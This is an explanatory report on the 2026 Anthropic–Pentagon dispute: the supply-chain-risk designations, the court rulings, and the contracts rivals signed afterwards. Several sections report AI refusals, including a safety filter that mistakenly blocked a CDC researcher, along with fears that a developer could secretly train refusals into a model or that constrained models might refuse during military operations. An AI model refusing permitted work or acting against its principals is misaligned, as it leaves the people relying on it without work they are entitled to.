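Anthropic pointed this out the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, and told customers that at most they would have to stop using Claude on Pentagon contracts. It had an obvious interest in calming them, but the government's lawyers described the effect in much the same way in a March 19 court filing, writing that contractors could not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts".

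A contractor may still struggle to tell which of its work counts as Pentagon work. An engineer might, for example, use Claude to write part of a commercial mapping program that her employer sells to the Army two years later. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

Large companies interpreted the rules differently at first. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* that Microsoft's lawyers thought the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects, while Lockheed Martin promised to follow Trump's and Hegseth's direction and look for other models. A cautious firm might drop Claude entirely to avoid keeping two sets of tools, and Anthropic would then lose business that the law still allows.

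Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the Section 4713 designation on September 25. Contractors therefore still cannot use Claude on Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Contractors remain uneasy after the ruling. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges had widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and added to the uncertainty.

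### What civilian agencies did

Most civilian agencies obeyed Trump's order within days. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its shared AI platform, on the day of the order, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff's access. An internal State Department message gave instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub". The Treasury, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and parts of the Commerce Department cut off access in early March. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work that used Anthropic's models.

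These agencies were acting on the president's instructions. Hegseth's designations covered only the Pentagon's own purchases, although Anthropic warned in its brief that the Section 4713 designation could start an interagency process leading to a government-wide ban. There is also little sign that the agencies had complaints of their own. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, whose safeguards were not set up for its work, and Lin found nothing to suggest that it was unhappy with how Anthropic handled the problem.

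Offices that handle personnel records and housing finance lost Claude almost at once, while the military kept it. If officials had been acting mainly out of fear of sabotage, they would probably have removed it from the military first. Continuity during a war is a fair reason to leave the military's tools in place, but it does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude in a week.

On March 26 Lin suspended Trump's civilian ban while the case continued, which allowed agencies to use Claude again but did not require them to. On April 7, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei held talks at the White House that Anthropic called productive. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos,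 and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to deploy it. The government did not explain to Lin why it was working this closely with a company it had called an intolerable risk, but the most likely reason is that it wanted Mythos.

### The reasons officials gave

Almost all of the government's written reasoning is in Michael's four pages. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In his account, the company went from a manageable negotiating problem to an unacceptable threat as it insisted on limits stricter than the law, sought an approval role, used the talks for publicity and questioned a military use that its terms allowed.

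The claim about disabling Claude failed in the lawsuit. Anthropic gave evidence that it hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. After that, the company cannot see what users type, alter the model or switch it off. The government did not rebut this, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

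They fell back on a narrower worry, that Anthropic could secretly build its moral views into a future model before delivering it. This is possible in principle, because training can make a model decline tasks and testers might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. But any AI developer could do the same, and Anthropic pointed out in its brief that a real saboteur would have signed the contract without objecting.

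That left the government relying on trust, and the judges disagree about what destroyed it. Lin blamed the publicity. Anthropic had refused in private for months before any official mentioned a supply-chain risk, the first threat came after newspapers had reported the dispute, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. The appeals court instead called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, in an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

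Anthropic would almost certainly have escaped the designation if it had signed before the deadline, as Hegseth had offered. But the refusal doesn't explain the severity of the response, because Hegseth could have ended the contracts if he had only wanted to be rid of unwelcome terms. Anger at the company's public stand and a wish to warn other labs probably also mattered, and they explain the severity better. Rosen reads the designation as an attempt to rewrite the terms on which leading AI companies do business with the government, and a mild penalty would have been a poor warning. Some officials had also disliked Anthropic's politics since well before the dispute.

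### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's principle is worth considering separately from how Hegseth enforced it. Elected officials, unlike a company's executives, are accountable for how the country fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money or change the law. Americans who think a lawful use of AI is wrong can press Congress to ban it, and a company that bans it through its terms of service bypasses that process.

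The power to restrict how the military uses software would not always belong to people Anthropic's supporters like. For example, a software company whose owners opposed aid to Ukraine could refuse to let the military use its products to plan the shipments. If the Pentagon bought from twenty such companies, it would have to work around each one's views on foreign policy.

There is also a practical argument that commanders have to know before an operation starts that their tools will be available, and they can't be sure of this because neither of Anthropic's restrictions has a clear boundary. For example, a warship under missile attack may need to let its defenses fire without a person approving each shot, and lawyers could argue for weeks about whether that makes them a fully autonomous weapon. A supplier's offer to consider exceptions by phone doesn't solve this problem, because the crew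 has only seconds to act.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its senior fellow Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

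Anthropic's best answer is that it had no veto in practice. Its usage policy was a promise by the customer, and the company could not see or block a forbidden use. If the Pentagon broke the promise in an emergency, Anthropic could only complain afterwards. The Pentagon could also use another company's model.

This only partly answers the objection. A department that intends to honour its contracts has to treat the terms as binding, whether or not the supplier checks. Switching models was also not easy, because Anthropic had been the first leading lab on the government's classified networks. As long as the military had no good substitute there, a veto over how it used Claude was fairly close to a veto over the work that depended on Claude.

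### The case for letting Anthropic set limits

Amodei argues that "lawful" is a poor test for surveillance when the law is out of date. He gives the example of personal data that agencies can already buy without a warrant, which a powerful model could turn into profiles "automatically and at massive scale". He also warned Michael that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

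Critics might reply that Congress should update the law. Amodei noted that members of both parties object to the government's purchases of data, but Congress had not stopped the purchases when he wrote. That could be a democratic decision to allow the practice or ordinary delay. Anthropic doesn't need to settle which, because it claims only that it may decline to supply the tool in the meantime, and the government remains free to buy or build another.

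The argument about weapons differs because it depends on the state of the technology and may stop applying as that changes. Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and he accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defense. He objects that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone, and that their mistakes would harm soldiers and civilians. He says that he offered to work with the Pentagon to improve the models' reliability, and that the Pentagon did not accept.

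A manufacturer usually knows its product's failures better than the buyer does, so Anthropic's warning about reliability should carry weight. But a warning would leave the decision with the Pentagon, which has its own rules for testing autonomous weapons, while Anthropic wanted a ban that only Anthropic could lift. On its own, the reliability argument justifies a warning more easily than a ban. The argument is stronger given that Hegseth wrote in his January memorandum that delay is worse than imperfect alignment, which gives a supplier less reason to rely on the Pentagon's testing.

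Anthropic's third argument is freedom of contract, meaning that a seller may decide what it sells and on what terms, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's terms for about two years. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, they never affected a government mission, but it cannot see how the government uses its product, so it is not well placed to know.

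If the company is right, the restrictions caused the military very little difficulty, but they also did very little to restrain it. In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He said such use would not have violated either of the company's restrictions. Rosen points out that militaries already use AI to generate targets and support decisions in wars such as those in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. A human gives the final approval in most of that work, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't apply to it.

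### Critics who object only to the punishment

A critic can accept that the Pentagon was entitled to reject Anthropic's terms and still think it was wrong to brand the company a security threat. Lin took this position on the law, and Anthropic itself says the Pentagon has the right to choose its suppliers.

Rosen's criticism of the government is useful evidence because she has little faith in usage policies. She argues that contracts cannot substitute for proper rules on military AI, which she wants policymakers to write. But she found no public evidence to justify treating a disagreement over contract terms as if it were foreign sabotage, and she worries that the precedent will make other companies wary of defense work. She also notes that some NATO members and partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have built Anthropic's models into joint programmes, and cannot be sure whether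 Washington will make them remove the models or who would pay for it.

Members of both parties objected. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the decision looked like "massive overreach" that would hurt the American AI industry and the military's access to the best technology. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called it a misuse of a tool meant for technology that adversaries control. A group of former officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, told lawmakers the decision was "a category error".

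According to Anthropic's brief, ordinary procurement rules allowed the Pentagon to end its agreement with Anthropic, deny the company new awards, or negotiate with its own main contractors to replace Claude with another model. Hegseth could also have limited the designation to projects with some connection to autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Both statutes required him to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He declared that none was, but Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives anyone had considered.

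The best defense of the designation is that Claude reached the Pentagon largely through other companies. Ending Anthropic's own agreement would have left the model running inside products from Palantir and others, and renegotiating each of those contracts would have taken time. A designation removes a supplier at every level at once. This is a reasonable argument for excluding Anthropic from Pentagon subcontracts, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from contractors' unrelated business or Trump's ban at non-military agencies.

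Thayer accepts that a company may refuse to supply the government, and Anthropic accepts that the government may then use another supplier. They disagree about what a company may do once the military already uses its product. Thayer thinks that a company gives up its right to hold back lawful uses when it lets the military come to depend on it. Anthropic replies that the military accepted its terms, came to depend on Claude under them, and then changed its mind. The record supports Anthropic on that point, but the Pentagon was free to change its mind and had no duty to offer the same terms again when it negotiated a new deployment.

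## Can a government lawfully punish a company for refusing?

A US agency may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, and Anthropic never disputed that in court. Its lawsuits challenged measures that went further. In federal court, Judge Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation because she found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Section 4713 designation.

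### Two statutes and two courts

Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. A supplier excluded under Section 4713 has to petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in a trial court in San Francisco, where it could also contest Trump's order and Hegseth's post. It filed that suit and its D.C. Circuit petition on March 9.

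| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
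| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance | Normally 30 days, unless the matter is urgent |
| Result for Anthropic | Won in August | Lost in September |

The differences in wording mattered a great deal, because "subvert" usually implies bad intent, while a person can "manipulate" a product for many reasons.

Section 3252 gives the supplier no hearing before the decision. Lin thought this made sense for a law about foreign enemies, who generally have no constitutional right to one. Instead, the secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Section 3252 restricts court review of some decisions, but Lawfare argued that this restriction cannot protect an action the statute does not authorize.

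### Lin's ruling that officials punished criticism

Lin first issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, a temporary order that restored the situation before Trump's post. The order still allowed the Pentagon to switch to other AI suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

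The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California based its final ruling, issued on August 27, mainly on the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have.

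The government's lawyers did not dispute the deterrent effect but argued that nothing a company says in connection with a contract negotiation counts as protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been arguing about how the government should use powerful AI, which matters to people well outside the negotiation. She also cited a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, in which the Supreme Court held that officials cannot get around the First Amendment by targeting a critic's business relationships.

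For evidence of motive, Lin could quote the officials. In a post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". In his risk assessment, Michael complained about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The harder question was whether the government would have acted even if Anthropic had refused in silence. Its lawyers said that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk. Lin answered partly by pointing to the government's latest argument, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. She reasoned that if the government feared this, signing the contract would not have prevented the designation. This inference is strained, because Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that it could avoid the designation by signing, and what his lawyers wrote months later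 is poor evidence of what he would have done.

Lin's evidence about the scale of the response is stronger, because a contract dispute with the Pentagon does not explain a ban at civilian agencies or why Hegseth announced the punishment online before anyone had written the risk assessment.

The government also asked for a more lenient test, from the 1968 Supreme Court case Pickering v. Board of Education. When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts use this test to weigh the speaker's rights against the government's need to run its own operations. Lin held that the test did not apply, because a customer has no power to forbid other companies to trade with a supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. But if Hegseth had only cancelled the contract, the test would have applied and Anthropic would have had a much harder case.

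Even then the government would not have been entirely free. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no. She wrote that existing law forbids that.

### No credible threat, and a flawed process

Lin found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a risk. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly for two years. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like a piece of hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). But that is true of every supplier's models, and in Lin's view Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

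She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and not from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but the regulation had not changed. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees and did not discuss a milder alternative in any of them. The government conceded that no statute authorised his order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers suggested that he could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no power to order it.

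Lin also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to a warning and a chance to respond before the government branded it a danger. She relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had labelled Hesai a "Chinese military company", and because the Pentagon had not shown any particular urgency, the court required it to disclose its unclassified evidence and hear from the company first. A hearing could well have changed the assessment of Anthropic. Michael mainly feared that the company could switch Claude off during an operation, and Anthropic could have explained in a letter why it can't.

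Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products. She still blocked the order because it was retaliation and Anthropic had no hearing, so her ruling leaves open whether a president could issue a similar order for a legitimate reason.

Thayer agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that a supplier's veto creates. Lin did largely set that concern aside, because she thought the Pentagon's freedom to change suppliers resolved it.

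### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

On April 8, D.C. Circuit Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But they described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", a phrase quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and weighed it against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war.

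At the hearing on May 19, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic and that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department that distrusts a supplier can simply stop dealing with it (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the statute.

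Most of the decision depends on the meaning of two ordinary verbs. According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, a developer that trains its model to turn down certain tasks is manipulating the product to deny a function, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. Katsas was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were "noble", but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

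This reading also made Anthropic's best technical point much less useful. The company again argued that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". That is a fair reply, because a military that wants current models must keep getting new ones from the supplier. But the Pentagon may not have been helpless, since it tests each new version and decides when to install it.

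The majority largely deferred to Hegseth on the rest. It accepted that he could make "a clean break" without examining every way each contractor might use Claude. It did not decide whether he was right to skip advance notice, because it thought any mistake had done no harm. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, the company had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind.

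The free speech claim failed because the majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The majority saw the company's support for more AI regulation as protected speech, but not as the reason for the exclusion.

### The times Claude declined government tasks

According to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority relied partly on past instances in which Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority linked these instances to a "deeply sobering prospect" that Hegseth had raised, in which overly constrained models shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

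The clearest known example of a refusal is a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which a safety filter blocked a disease researcher by mistake. Lin was asking whether Anthropic might sabotage a system, and the incident is almost no evidence of that. But the majority in the other court asked whether Anthropic builds a product that sometimes withholds a function, and a single refusal shows that it does.

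The incident is weak evidence of a danger to soldiers. The Pentagon was using Claude Gov, whose monitoring software scored requests for risk but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. But training still shapes how Claude Gov behaves, and nobody can guarantee that a model will never refuse an unfamiliar request in a crisis.

Nobody can guarantee that a model will never refuse a request, whichever company makes it. On the ARMOR benchmark of military questions, a Chinese model refused slightly more often than Claude. If a supplier counts as a risk because its model sometimes refuses, the Pentagon could probably designate any AI developer it buys from as one.

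### Henderson's dissent

Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the May hearing. In her dissent, she accepted that the case depended on the word "manipulate" but thought the majority had read it in isolation. The verbs around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it, and on that approach "manipulate" should also describe something hostile.

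She found support in the statute's history, which in her view showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as CCIA quotes her. She concluded that the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Henderson also said that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing to enforce its own terms would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation, and that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

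Henderson's reading fits the rest of the list better, though the majority's has some support in the text. Congress wrote "an adversary" and "subvert" in 2010 and "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, which suggests that it wanted a broader law. But "any person" could cover criminals and disloyal employees without covering honest suppliers. Under the majority's definitions, a mapping company that sold the Army a licence for 500 users and blocked the 501st would also be denying a function, and it is hard to believe that Congress meant to treat that as a threat to national security.

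### How far the courts really disagree

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, because that statute's definition is narrower. It reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon work, not Trump's order or Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Both courts could be right about the measures they reviewed, because the Pentagon could have excluded Claude over a contract term while Trump and Hegseth imposed the wider bans out of anger.

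The two courts are harder to reconcile on free speech, since both examined Michael's reasoning. The majority contrasted the contract dispute with Anthropic's general support for AI regulation. Lin focused more on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demands, which Michael had listed among his reasons for considering it a greater risk. It is quite possible that no one at the Pentagon cared about Anthropic's views on regulation but that several people there were furious about its interviews.

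The rulings also clash on whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. In *Hesai* the D.C. Circuit refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Five weeks later the majority held that Anthropic could no longer show harm, because Hegseth had by then considered its arguments and rejected them. But Hegseth had ended his February post with "This decision is final," and an official who has said that in public is much less likely to be persuaded afterwards than beforehand.

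### Which measures are in force

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Section 4713 exclusion from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it | In force |
| Section 3252 designation | Struck down |
| Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Struck down |
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked |
| The Pentagon's ordinary power to end contracts and choose other suppliers | Never in dispute |

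Lin's decision on Section 3252 makes little difference to military sales, because the Section 4713 exclusion keeps Claude out of the same systems and others. Her decision matters much more for civilian agencies and for contractors' other business, though an agency that found a replacement in March may see no reason to switch back.

Both rulings could still change. Bot Mutiny noted that the Associated Press expected the government to fight Lin's August decision and that WIRED expected years of appeals in both cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its October petition for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of hostility.

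The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the split decision, Henderson's dissent and the tension with *Hesai* all give the other judges reasons to reconsider the ruling.

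### What the next company to refuse can expect

A company that refuses the government's terms can expect to lose the contract. It could sue if officials dropped it purely to silence criticism, but that motive is hard to prove when the two sides also genuinely disagree over terms.

Whether the government can go further depends largely on which statute it uses and how carefully officials behave. Much of Lin's evidence came from angry posts and from paperwork that officials wrote after announcing their decision. Better-advised officials could use Section 4713, give the supplier notice, cite only the contract term and avoid posting about the dispute. If the September ruling survives, an exclusion handled this way would probably hold up in court. The heads of other agencies have the same power over their own purchases, so several of them could exclude the same company.

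The rulings also make it hard for a company to decide whether to refuse publicly. Anthropic's public statements gave it a strong First Amendment claim, and a company that refuses in private has less protected speech to cite. But the same statements seem to have made officials angrier. Keeping quiet might help a company avoid punishment, but under the majority's reading of Section 4713, it would not be a defense if the government punished the company anyway.

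Even a company with a good case may have to wait for relief. Lin blocked Trump's ban after 27 days, but the Section 4713 exclusion has been in force for nine months.

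## Did rivals take the Pentagon's business, and on what terms?

Rivals took over Claude's work at the Pentagon within about seven months, under agreements that allow any lawful use. OpenAI kept limits fairly close to Anthropic's and says it enforces them partly with software it runs itself. Google reportedly accepted weaker limits, and xAI's terms are secret. Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon delay and extra work, but there is little sign that it stopped the military from doing anything it wanted.

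### Who replaced Claude, and when

The Pentagon had planned to use several suppliers before its dispute with Anthropic. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform for more than three million troops, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and officials said Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). On February 9, OpenAI confirmed its place on the platform in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). The dispute ended the plan to add Claude.

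GenAI.mil is for unclassified work. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that in mid-February Claude was still the only one of the four models on the Pentagon's classified networks, but the department was already negotiating with the other three developers to add theirs. xAI had a deal for classified use by February 23. OpenAI reached one on February 27, within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, and Google followed in late April.

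On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use". The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours after the first announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Oracle (2026) confirmed its agreement in similar words.

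Of the eight companies with agreements, only OpenAI, Google and xAI were realistic substitutes for Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were included largely because they run the clouds that models need, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released any model by July, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Hegseth (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). Smaller firms also benefited, and by April generals and investors were calling little-known defense AI start-ups, according to Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*.

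The rivals would have won some of this business anyway. Before Trump issued his order, Google and OpenAI already had places on GenAI.mil, and xAI had its classified deal. Anthropic lost its place on GenAI.mil, its position as the only leading lab on the classified networks, and its role in Palantir's Maven Smart System.

It is hard to say how much money moved with the work. The Pentagon capped its 2025 awards to the four labs at $200 million each, but there seems to be no public figure for what it paid any of them, and its May announcement gave no values. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, according to Air Force Times (2026), but that is also a potential value, and the share that goes to the model's developer is not public.

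### OpenAI's version of the limits

OpenAI says it has the same two restrictions as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), where it argued that the deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's".

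OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Its weapons clause bars the model from controlling autonomous weapons by itself only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve every attack. The clause therefore does not stop the model from directing an autonomous weapon that the policy allows. Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply even to those weapons.

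The original surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and listed the laws that the Pentagon had to follow, so a search that complied with those laws would probably have been allowed. After what The Intercept (2026) called "widespread criticism" of the vague terms, OpenAI announced new wording on March 2. The contract now forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources.

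As critics say, OpenAI's limits on weapons therefore only restate existing law, and the first surveillance clause mostly did the same. The amended contract goes further than the law by forbidding the use of purchased data for deliberate monitoring, which is often legal. A government lawyer could still argue that the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", narrow the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, but that reading would be strained because the next clause spells out the ban "for the avoidance of doubt". Tillipman's objection to the word "intentionally" is harder to answer.

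Two of OpenAI's other assurances are difficult to check. It says the Pentagon "affirmed" that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but the clauses it published do not include this promise. It also says the contract holds the Pentagon to current laws and policies even if they later change. The published text gives a date only for the weapons directive, in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers only to "Department policy". This could matter soon, because Trump's June memorandum ordered an update of the directive.

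OpenAI has a better case on enforcement. It says it runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards, keeps "full discretion" over them, and can update the software that screens requests. It also says its staff with security clearances work alongside the government. Anthropic could not see what users typed. If OpenAI's description is accurate, its written limits are weaker than those Anthropic wanted, but it is much more likely than Anthropic was to notice when someone breaks them.

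OpenAI says it can change the safeguards around a model that the military is using, while Anthropic could not change Claude in the middle of an operation. This makes Michael's fear that Anthropic might do so look odd. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more or added conditions that OpenAI did not publish. The terms may also have changed since February. Warren asked Hegseth in July whether OpenAI's May agreement used the same language, and the June memorandum restricts the changes that suppliers can make without approval.

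OpenAI also argues that its model cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on board, and its model runs only in the cloud. This is only partly convincing, because a drone with a satellite link could receive its targets from a model in a distant data center. The cloud rule does prevent the Pentagon from putting the model in a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its signals. The ability to operate despite jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons.

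The Pentagon probably accepted these limits from OpenAI after rejecting Anthropic's partly because of their form. OpenAI's original clauses mostly refer to the government's own rules, so the Pentagon could sign them without conceding that a supplier may forbid a lawful use. Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, says in NPR's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) that contractors do not usually set such terms, because the Pentagon would then be "negotiating use cases for every contract". But the March amendment forbids some lawful surveillance, and the Pentagon accepted it within days of punishing Anthropic. Bad relations with Anthropic therefore probably mattered as well as the principle.

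### What Google and the others agreed to

Google has not published its contract, but eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes some of the wording, as reported by the technology news site The Information. In the reported wording, Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

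"Should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual wording for a binding ban. It is also unclear whether the words about human oversight apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If they do, the clause would allow mass surveillance as long as someone supervised it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the terms of his employer's deal "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, Google said it remained committed to the "consensus" against both uses, but repeated the qualification about human oversight.

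The table compares these deals with the terms Anthropic tried to keep. The OpenAI column uses the extracts the company published, and the Google column relies on The Information's reporting.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI and the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Lawful uses outside the two restrictions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Lawful operational use" |
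| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | Unpublished |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | Not where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | Unpublished |
| Who decides what is lawful | The two restrictions apply even to lawful uses | Published extracts do not say | Google cannot veto lawful government decisions | Unpublished |
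| Model safeguards | Trained into the model, with no control after delivery | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them on request | Unpublished |
| Can the supplier withdraw? | Not known | Yes, if the Pentagon breaks the terms | Unpublished | Unpublished |
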